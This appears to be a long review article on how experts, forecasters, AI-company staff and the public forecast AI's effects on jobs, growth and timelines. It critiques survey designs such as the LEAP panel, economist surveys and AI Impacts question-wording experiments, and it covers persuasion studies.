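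Among both Anthropic staff and US workers, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher national unemployment, and the two expectations rose together at a very similar rate in each group. IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that most staff expected unemployment above 12 percent in 2030, while most US workers expected about 8 percent or less. The rate at the time was 4.2 percent. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups seem to have similar theories of the labor market but have had different experiences of what AI can do.

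That explanation is plausible. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and one of the authors, estimates that the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI. Staff have larger budgets for AI tools and often try models before their release. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents inside the company were logging six times as many working hours as its employees. But experience is probably not the whole explanation, because the groups mostly agree about what AI can do today. They differ more clearly in how much time AI saves them.

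Other differences could produce the same gap. People who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to apply for a job at an AI company, and once there they have a financial interest in its success. They also hear what their colleagues and managers think. Most staff expected unemployment of at least 10 percent. Amodei, their chief executive, had warned of 10 to 20 percent the year before, so their forecasts may not be independent of his.

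Expectations also varied by occupation. Americans in repair, production and transport jobs expected AI to take over the least of their work, while those in technology, business and finance expected more. Comparing Anthropic's staff with software engineers at other companies would remove some of this difference. It would not fix the problem that Anthropic was asking its own employees about the technology it sells, although, according to the study, their answers are not company forecasts.

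The public sample was drawn from people who had signed up for an online panel, so it excludes adults who do not use the internet, and weighting by age, education and income cannot fully correct for that. Between 12 and 21 percent answered "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues excluded those answers from their percentages. If they had counted everyone asked, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery would have been between 31 and 34 percent instead of 39 percent. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

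The growth estimate excludes even more people. It includes only the 3,259 adults, about three fifths of those asked about 2030, who answered every question used in the model. People with no clear view of AI's future are probably underrepresented, and there is no way to tell what growth rate their beliefs would imply.

### What goes with higher expectations

Workers who use AI more think they are more likely to lose their jobs to it. Hartley and colleagues found that people who use generative AI at work put the chance at 25 percent on average, compared with 18 percent among those who do not. They asked non-users only in the last wave of the survey, so part of this difference may reflect when people answered. Among users, each additional ten hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher, even when comparing workers of similar background in the same broad occupational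 group. That is a modest effect, given that the typical user spends five hours a week using the technology.

Workers in jobs that AI could affect are also more fearful. The average was 21 percent in occupations that researchers rate as more exposed to language models, compared with 16 percent in less exposed ones. Yet Hartley and colleagues found no clear effect of AI on layoffs or job openings in the exposed occupations. They think workers learn what AI can replace by using it, rather than by seeing colleagues lose their jobs.

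Hartley and colleagues also found that more fearful workers were more likely to use AI for programming and technology design, and less fearful ones for writing. They suggest that programmers see AI doing the core of their job, while people who use it for drafts see a helpful assistant. This explanation fits programmers well, but it's less convincing for equipment maintenance, which is also associated with more fear, and for writing, which is the core of some people's jobs.

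In other surveys, users are more optimistic. In the October survey from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 80 percent of people who had used a chatbot in the previous week expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, compared with 83 percent of all adults. The gap between users and everyone else is larger, because the figure for all adults includes users. If about 65 percent of adults were users, as in Rainie and Anderson's survey in May, the figure for everyone else would be nearly 90 percent. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) finds that customers who delegate the most work to its Claude models expect AI to take on more of their tasks, but are also the most optimistic about their pay and job security.

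These results can all be true, because losing one's own job, national job losses and future pay are different things. Anthropic's survey also covers only its customers, so it may miss people who tried to automate their work, found it frightening or useless, and stopped using Claude.

None of these studies shows that using AI changes what people expect. Worried workers may use AI more because they want to keep up. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 30 percent of those who use chatbots at work said wanting to keep up was an extremely or very important reason they did so. An employer who plans to cut staff may also push the remaining workers to use AI, which would make them both use it more and worry more. Comparing people within broad occupational groups doesn't rule this out, since two programmers with the same education can work for very different companies.

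In the Swedish survey, among people who expected an uncontrollable superintelligence, those who rated their own knowledge of AI higher tended to expect it later, with a correlation of 0.14. Age explains part of this correlation, because older respondents rated their knowledge lower and expected superintelligence sooner. Holding age constant, using the correlations that Fors Connolly and colleagues published, reduces the figure to about 0.09. Self-rated knowledge had no significant relationship with when people expected the other five developments.

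Self-rated knowledge of AI was more closely related to whether people expected AI to matter at all. Swedes who rated their knowledge as good had 2.8 times the odds of being in the optimistic group rather than the small group that expected little change. Education had a similar relationship. But people were rating their own knowledge, and someone excited about AI may feel better informed than a skeptic who knows just as much.

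Most of the evidence about the effect of news coverage comes from timing. The jump in concern that Pew measured between 2022 and 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but the release brought both heavy news coverage and millions of people's first conversation with a chatbot, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. Fors Connolly and colleagues mention that the Nobel Prize for the researchers behind AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, was announced during their fieldwork. The announcement came in October 2024, less than two weeks before the survey closed, so it can explain little of the Swedes' optimism about medicine.

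A better hint comes from September 2026, when Morning Consult repeated the expectations survey with 7,613 adults. Junghwan Park reports that the share expecting AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39 to 44 percent in about a month. Few people's jobs can have changed much in that time, so news is a likely cause. Implied growth hardly moved, from 5.4 to 5.6 percent. If news raised expectations of scientific discoveries, it had little effect on what people expected AI to do for everyday work. But the survey did not link people's answers to the news they had seen. Testing whether news changed their expectations would require an experiment in which randomly chosen groups see different information.

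## What experts and forecasters expect

In surveys of specialists, respondents assign probabilities to defined events, and some spend a full working day on their answers. Most expect AI to matter a great deal in the coming decades. But economists forecast growth not far above past trends, even when told to assume that AI will soon surpass people at most tasks.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

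In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, began surveying the same group of people about AI every month. The project, known as LEAP, aims to find out what experts and the public believe about AI and why, according to its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Many of the public participants had been especially engaged in earlier studies, so they may think about forecasting more than the average American does.

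In one question, panelists estimate how likely AI is to have reached each level of the Technological Richter Scale by 2040. The statistician and writer Nate Silver devised the scale to rank technologies by their effect on society. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked the question in summer 2025 and repeated it between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average answers, and the bottom row is calculated from them by subtraction.

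| Level | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 7 or lower, technology of the decade or less | Credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |

Transformative AI corresponds roughly to level 9 or above, so the average expert gives it a 35 percent chance of happening by 2040, and the average superforecaster gives it about 32 percent. Both groups think the most likely single level is an effect like that of electricity.

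Among people who answered both surveys, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. These averages treat the levels as evenly spaced, so moving from credit cards to electricity counts as much as moving from agriculture to the rise of humans. Most participants changed their forecast by one level or less, while about 15 percent raised it by more than one level and 11 percent lowered it by more than one. The clearest change was toward level 8, which 53 percent of experts now consider the most likely outcome, up from 38 percent.

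The same survey used a demanding definition of AGI. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labor it replaces, and outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert thought there was an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047.

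Experts' answers imply that AGI becomes as likely as not some time in the late 2050s, rather than by 2050. Multiplying by the 80 percent gives a 20 percent chance by 2039 and a 40 percent chance by 2050. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from different questions.

The 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 is well below the 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2040. Part of the difference may be that the higher figure is an average, which a few very high answers can raise. AI could also transform society before it outperforms top professionals in every office job, for instance by speeding up science.

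People who choose to take part in AI forecasting contests expect much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its previous survey gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. That definition is easier to meet in one respect, because it has no cost limit, but the gap of about 20 years is probably due more to who answered. The institute recruits its experts by profession and reputation, while the AI Futures Project's survey is open to anyone who wants to take it.

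Superforecasters expect AI to reach nearer milestones sooner than experts do. Their median date for an AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Yet superforecasters expect AI to affect society slightly less by 2040. They seem to expect a longer delay between capability and its effects, or to think that software tasks matter less for the rest of the economy.

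A later survey, from June and July 2026, asked what would happen to health and wealth at different speeds of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the median expert's answers:

- US life expectancy in 2100 would be 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. It is now 79.
- Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow.
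- Advanced economies would grow by 5 percent in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with about 2 percent a year over the past two decades. The median expert saw a one in ten chance of at least 10 percent.
- Emerging and developing economies would grow by about 6 percent even if progress is rapid. They grew by 4.4 percent in 2025.

Some panelists thought AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close the usual route out of poverty for poorer ones. In almost every scenario, forecasters expected average life satisfaction worldwide to be about the same in 2040 as it is now. They pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic had changed it much.

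### An error in how the panel's report presented one question

An early LEAP survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI outcompetes every human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The survey asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. Their average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent, but the institute's report originally presented this as the chance they saw of the world most closely matching that scenario.

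Yarrow Bouchard, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, explains why it matters. Suppose a panelist believes there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, and expects 90 percent of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent if it doesn't, because some people misjudge the progress or define "rapid" differently. The panelist would then expect about 36 percent of the panel to vote "rapid" (0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20). A report that treated that 36 percent as a probability would overstate the panelist's belief by more than half.

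An answer of 36 percent is best only if the goal is to minimize the average squared error, which is how the institute scores the question. If the institute used absolute error instead, the panelist should answer 20 percent, the more likely of the two outcomes. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. Some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress while others predicted the vote, so it is unclear exactly what the 23 percent measures.

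The institute corrected the wording wherever the report mentioned the result. It defended asking about a vote because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but a vote can be counted and used to score the forecasts. It also said that each of the report's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted both points but wanted the survey to ask separately about the vote and people's own probabilities, which would have avoided the problem with little extra effort.

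The AGI question from 2026 also depends on a vote, since panelists forecast whether most of them will agree that AGI exists. The institute describes that question correctly, but a panelist who expects colleagues to be slow to admit that AGI has arrived should give a later date than when they think it will arrive.

### What economists forecast

The most detailed survey of economists comes from the same institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, with academic co-authors. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers from 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Although it paid experts $100 an hour, only about 3 percent of the 4,866 invited experts completed it, and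 the sample includes just two of the prominent economists the researchers had hoped to recruit. They weighted the economists' answers by experience and region to match the people invited, but weighting can't correct for a special interest in AI among those who accepted.

Respondents first said how likely each of three scenarios was to be the best description of AI in 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
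- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can replace any freelance programmer, paralegal or customer service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone uses it. On average, economists gave them probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. As in the LEAP question, respondents were predicting an expert panel's verdict, so these figures may also differ somewhat from their own beliefs. Even the slow scenario includes considerable progress, and respondents who expected less had no better option.

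Respondents then forecast the economy, both overall and assuming each scenario had come true. The table gives median forecasts for annual US growth in the late 2040s and for labor-force participation in 2050. Participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025.

| Group | Growth, overall | Growth, if rapid | Participation, overall | Participation, if rapid |
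|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Annual growth of 3.5 percent would be high for a rich country, but the US economy averaged more than that between 1951 and 1973. At 3.5 percent, the economy would double in 20 years, while Christiano's "slow" takeoff requires doubling in four. Karger and colleagues calculate that growing at 3.5 percent rather than 2.5 percent would still make the economy 25 percent larger by 2050.

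Economists expect labor force participation in 2050 to be 4.2 percentage points lower if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. In a population of about 270 million people aged 16 and over, that is roughly 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million lost jobs. Hardly any of this would show up in the unemployment rate, which counts only people looking for work. Even in the rapid scenario, economists expect unemployment of 6 percent in 2050, and AI experts expect 8 percent. Both figures are below the 10 to 20 percent that Amodei warned of for 2030.

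The economists were also very unsure about the rapid scenario. When the researchers pooled the economists' probabilities, they found about a one in seven chance that fewer than 45 percent of adults would be in the labor force by 2050, far below any share the US has recorded.

The economists surveyed expect machines that outperform people at most tasks to raise growth by only about a percentage point. Their most common explanation was that the technology would spread slowly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. If AI progress is rapid and AI surpasses people at most of their work by 2030, the median economist expects generative AI to assist with 24 percent of working hours that year and 62 percent in 2050.

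*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that economists also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an aging population, trade wars and the lack of any precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a developed economy. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these factors. Some added that GDP might stop being a useful measure in a world that had changed so much.

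The lack of precedent is a weaker argument in this scenario than in an ordinary forecast, because machines that can do most human work would also be unprecedented. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their survey may have encouraged people to rely on history by prominently displaying past data next to each question. But the LEAP experts also forecast far less than explosive growth, at 5 percent in advanced economies if progress is rapid, so the survey's sample of economists isn't the only reason for the low figures.

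### Whether experts disagree about AI or about the economy

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree "about the AI, not about the economics", meaning that skeptics and optimists would predict much the same economy if they agreed on what AI will be able to do. Karger and colleagues tested this claim and reached the opposite conclusion.

Their method splits up variance, a measure of spread equal to the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose economists A and B agree that growth will be 4 percent if AI progress is rapid and 2 percent otherwise. A gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and B gives it 30 percent, so their overall forecasts are 2.2 and 2.6 percent. Each forecast is 0.2 points from the mean of 2.4, so the variance is 0.2², or 0.04, and all of it comes from their disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress is.

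Suppose instead that A and B both give rapid progress a 20 percent chance. A expects growth of 3 percent if it happens and 2 percent otherwise, while B expects 5 and 3 percent. With rapid progress, their forecasts are each one point from the mean of 4, so the variance is 1. Without it, they are each half a point from the mean of 2.5, so the variance is 0.25. Weighting by the chance of each scenario gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.4. All of this variance comes from disagreement about the economy, because A and B agree on the chance of rapid progress.

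Real forecasters differ in both ways and are also unsure of their own answers. Karger and colleagues therefore divided the total variance into four parts. They combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one, because they had asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for the future overall. These are the results for economists:

| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Labor-force participation, 2050 |
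|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the economy within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in economists' growth forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement among them. The typical economist thought growth in the late 2020s could easily be anywhere from 1 to 4 percent. Nearly all of the disagreement is about how a given level of AI would affect the economy.

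But disagreement about AI accounts for such a tiny share of the variance because the economists believe AI makes little difference to growth. Its contribution is the squared gap in growth between the scenarios, multiplied by the variance of the probabilities people give to rapid progress. In the first example the gap was 2 points and each probability was 0.1 from the mean, so the contribution was 2² × 0.1², or 0.04 again. Among the real economists the gap for 2030 is only about one point. Half of them put the chance of rapid progress between 6.7 and 20 percent, which suggests a standard deviation (a typical distance from the mean) of a little under 10 points. The contribution is therefore about 1² × 0.1², or 0.01, out of a total variance of 2.2. Even if economists disagreed far more about AI, it would hardly affect their growth forecasts.

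If everyone expected rapid progress to add ten points to growth, the same disagreement about AI would contribute 10² × 0.1², or 1, almost three times what disagreement about the economy contributes now. So Cunningham could be right about people who think very capable AI would cause explosive growth, and Karger and colleagues could be right about the economists they surveyed.

Cunningham's claim also fits some of the published research. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, also economists, review models of explosive growth. Karger and colleagues note that the three partly agree on the mechanisms. The three economists apply those mechanisms to very different levels of AI.

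The scenarios also leave room for disagreement about AI, because they specify what it can do by 2030 but not over the next 20 years. Two economists who give different forecasts for 2050 may therefore be assuming different AI capabilities. This may partly explain why disagreement within scenarios accounts for so much more of the variance in participation by 2050 than by 2030, when its share is 11.6 percent. Karger and colleagues add that people may have read the same scenario differently. Respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

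Combining the slow and moderate scenarios hides economists' wide disagreement about which of the two was more likely. But the median growth forecasts for 2030 in those scenarios are only 0.6 percentage points apart, so a rough calculation suggests that this disagreement accounts for no more than about 2 percent of the total variance.

Anthropic's survey of its staff and the public, described in the previous section, seems to support Cunningham, since Sacher and colleagues attributed the gap between the two groups to different views of AI rather than of the labor market. Their growth figures can't settle the matter, because they all come from one economic model, which means any gap in growth has to come from beliefs about AI and how people use it. The link between expected automation and expected unemployment was similar in both groups, which is better evidence. But this is a comparison of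 group averages, whereas Karger and colleagues mostly measured differences among individual economists. Two groups can have the same average relationship even if people within each group disagree strongly.

AI experts and economists still disagree when told to assume the same rapid scenario, with AI experts forecasting growth of 5.3 percent in the late 2040s and economists 3.5 percent. Both forecasts are far below the growth of around 30 percent a year that some researchers consider possible with AI of this kind. If people disagreed only about capability, fixing the scenario should have brought these forecasts much closer together. This evidence counts against the strongest version of Cunningham's claim, but we can infer little from it about how people who already expect explosive growth would disagree.

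### What AI researchers expect after human-level AI

Economists forecast AI's effect on output, but AI researchers have answered a question closer to the idea of a takeoff: how quickly would technology advance once high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists? In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research project AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Each survey had between 352 and 2,778 respondents.

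*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in 2016 saw a 20 percent chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after HLMI, and an 80 percent chance that it would be within 30 years. A smooth curve through those two points reaches 50 percent after nine or ten years. So the typical researcher expected a large acceleration, but probably not within two years. Under Bostrom's definitions, a change over about a decade is closer to a slow takeoff than a fast one.

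Respondents to the same survey rated the chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. In this argument, AI improves AI research, the better AI that results improves it further, and progress accelerates rapidly.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% |
| 61–80% | 17% |
| 41–60% | 21% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% |

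Half of the researchers thought the argument was probably wrong, but only about a quarter gave it a 20 percent chance or less of being right. This is compatible with their other answer, because someone can expect technology to advance much faster within 30 years of HLMI and still doubt that a feedback loop would cause this quickly.

These answers came years before ChatGPT, when AI doing AI research seemed far off. Researchers who now use AI agents to write most of their code might answer differently, either because a feedback loop of AI improving AI seems more plausible or because they have seen what still slows research down.

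Experts' forecasts for human-level AI have moved a lot. AI Impacts reports that the combined forecast for full automation of labor was 2116 in the 2023 survey, down from 2164 a year earlier. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought* gives the 2024 results. A forecast that can move by nearly half a century in a year is weak evidence for any particular date, though the change shows that opinion was moving earlier.

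AI Impacts' method of combining answers also makes the dates look more like a consensus than they are. AI Impacts fits a probability curve to each person's answers, averages the curves and takes the date at which the average reaches 50 percent, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. If half the researchers expected HLMI around 2035 and the other half around 2090, the combined date would fall in between, in a period that almost nobody considered likely. The 2047 date for HLMI that Grace and colleagues reported from the 2023 survey is the 50 percent point on an averaged curve of this kind.

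Sarma and colleagues point out two further weaknesses of such surveys. People may go into AI research because they are optimistic about it, and no expert has a track record of predicting AGI, so nobody can check how well calibrated they are. Economists know a lot about how past technologies spread but have never observed one that could do most human work.

Economists and AI researchers do seem to expect different things. The nearest economic measure of technological progress is total factor productivity, which is output growth that more labor and capital cannot explain. It grew by about 1 percent in 2025, and the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expect it to grow by 2.5 percent a year in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid. That increase would be remarkable, but it may not be what AI researchers had in mind when they gave an 80 percent chance of "dramatically" faster progress.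 HLMI is also a higher standard than the rapid scenario, since it covers every task, including any that would otherwise hold back the rest of the economy. Giving both groups the same definition of AI, and asking each for a growth rate ten years after its arrival, would show how much they actually disagree.

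## Experiments on what changes people's expectations

Surveys record what people expect at one moment, and most explanations of their answers rest on correlations. Researchers can learn more about what changes expectations by giving randomly chosen groups different questions or information. In experiments so far, changing the wording of a question has shifted forecasts by decades, while headlines, warnings and arguments have mostly shifted opinions slightly.

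### The wording of the question

AI Impacts included experiments of this kind in its surveys of AI researchers. In 2023 it asked some researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about full automation of labor. Their combined forecasts were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labor. Grace and colleagues also found a gap of more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

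AI Impacts also varied what it asked researchers to estimate. Half gave the years by which they thought the chance of HLMI would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. In the combined forecasts, the chance reached 50 percent after 17 years for the first group and 34 years for the second. The 2047 date comes from giving the two groups equal weight.

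Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers. These are the medians:

| Milestone | Researchers asked for years | Researchers asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Full automation of labor | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

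Someone who thinks HLMI has even odds of arriving within 20 years should answer "50 percent" when asked for its chance of arriving by then. The median researcher asked that question answered 30 percent. AI Impacts assigned the two forms of the question at random, so the difference must come from the form and not from who answered.

Most researchers therefore probably work out a date only when a survey asks for one, and the question influences how they do it. A list of 10, 20 and 40 years may suggest that those are the sensible periods to consider, while asking for the year by which AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving makes people imagine an early arrival. Adamczewski notes that one could call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree.

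AI researchers disagree about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, and may not realize how much. Among researchers who got the same question, about 15 percent put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 4 percent or less, and about 15 percent put it at 75 percent or more. Yet when AI Impacts asked researchers how far their views on timing differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10 percent said "a lot".

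Question wording does not explain why the combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. Even with the wording that produced later dates, respondents in 2023 expected it in 34 years, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. Nobody knows which wording gives the more accurate date.

Adamczewski favors pooling the answers about HLMI and full automation into a single forecast, which gives a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. One reason is that readers otherwise tend to see only one of the two dates. Of seven articles Adamczewski found that cited either result, six gave only the HLMI date and none gave only the full automation date. Pooling would fix this selective reporting, but it would also hide how much the answer depends on which question is asked.

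### Headlines, timelines and political statements

Few randomized experiments have tested whether information about AI changes what people expect to happen. Most experiments that give people such information measure worry or support for policies instead, which can change while a person's forecast stays the same.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common criticism that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Each participant read five headlines with short introductions, all on the same topic, which was either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI. A control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite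 real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ only in content.

Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. This is equivalent to about one in four people moving up by one point. On a ten-point scale, the effect was 0.31 points, which is proportionally smaller and was not statistically significant after correcting for testing many hypotheses.

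In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference just short of significance after the correction. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that existential warnings do not consistently distract people, and their data are evidence against a large effect right after reading a few headlines. But critics mainly worry that years of such coverage will change what journalists report and governments fund, and a short online experiment can't test that.

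Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign groups and a think tank, likewise report that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether the date in a forecast about AI affects people's views. In March 2024 they divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no forecast. According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income. Taken together, the three groups that read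 a forecast were more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the fourth group, but the forecasts had no effect on the policies people wanted.

UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the texts also did little to change when people expected job losses to occur. Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry, perhaps because it seemed more credible than a warning about 2026. This explanation is plausible but has little support. Menon and Zhang did not test how credible participants found the forecasts. Each group also had only about 600 people, and a significant result for one date but not the other two does not show that the dates had different effects.

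One paper calls Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". This is compatible with researchers' forecasts moving by decades when the question changes, because a person can have a settled feeling that their job is safe without a settled date for when a machine could do it. An expert's date gives such a person little reason to change that feeling.

Longer texts about AI's economic effects had more effect, at least for a while. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Participants read an optimistic, balanced or pessimistic statement by a fictitious politician about AI and automation, and had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. A control group read no statement. The table gives the differences from the control group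 in percentage points.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Would sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene, so even the pessimistic statement changed the answer of only about one person in 15. The statements mostly influenced people who had started with the opposite view, and none made people more willing to sign a petition. About 43 percent of all participants said they would sign one, but about 3 percent did.

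Reading a statement changed what people wanted politicians to do about AI, but it made no significant difference to how likely they thought they were to lose their own job to technology.

About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences in policy views. A rough calculation suggests that a survey of this size would probably have detected the original effects on support for intervention, but could easily have missed effects half as large. The influence of the statements therefore faded, though some of it may have survived. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump won the US election and the German government fell, and such events may influence policy views more than a page of text does.

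Seeing AI do one's own work may be more persuasive than reading about it. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anelli and co-authors showed workers videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos changed support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. This is broadly consistent with Hartley and colleagues' finding that people who use AI more at work are more afraid of losing their jobs to it. The video experiment has the advantage of random assignment, but its result concerns policy views rather than expected job losses.

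Older experiments on automation had equally mixed results. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a study of employers, summarizes several. In 2022, Golin and Rauh found that information about automation increased support for redistribution but had little effect on plans to retrain. In 2023, Lergetporer and co-authors found that workers underestimated how easily machines could do their jobs, and that they changed their training plans when told how easily this could happen.

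*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the largest shift but has the weakest design. It studied the audience of a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard University. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. The people who knew least about the subject shifted most. But there was no control group, and an audience that starts at 50 percent is far from typical. The shift also does not show that 70 percent is closer to the truth, since a persuasive speaker with the opposite view might have lowered the same audience's estimates.

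### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In their 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration because opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

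The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in an earlier forecasting tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups read background material and debated in an online forum. Every two weeks, participants also had a video call with an opponent in which they had to summarize each other's views.

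| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The arguments probably caused even less of this movement than the table suggests. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Some skeptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them, and their average fell from 0.54 to 0.46 percent even though their median rose. A comparison group that followed the news without debating would have helped separate the effect of the arguments from that of events.

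Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding did not explain their disagreement. But the institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and such people are presumably hard to persuade. The result is therefore weaker evidence about people who are new to the subject, like those whose expectations changed most at Harvard.

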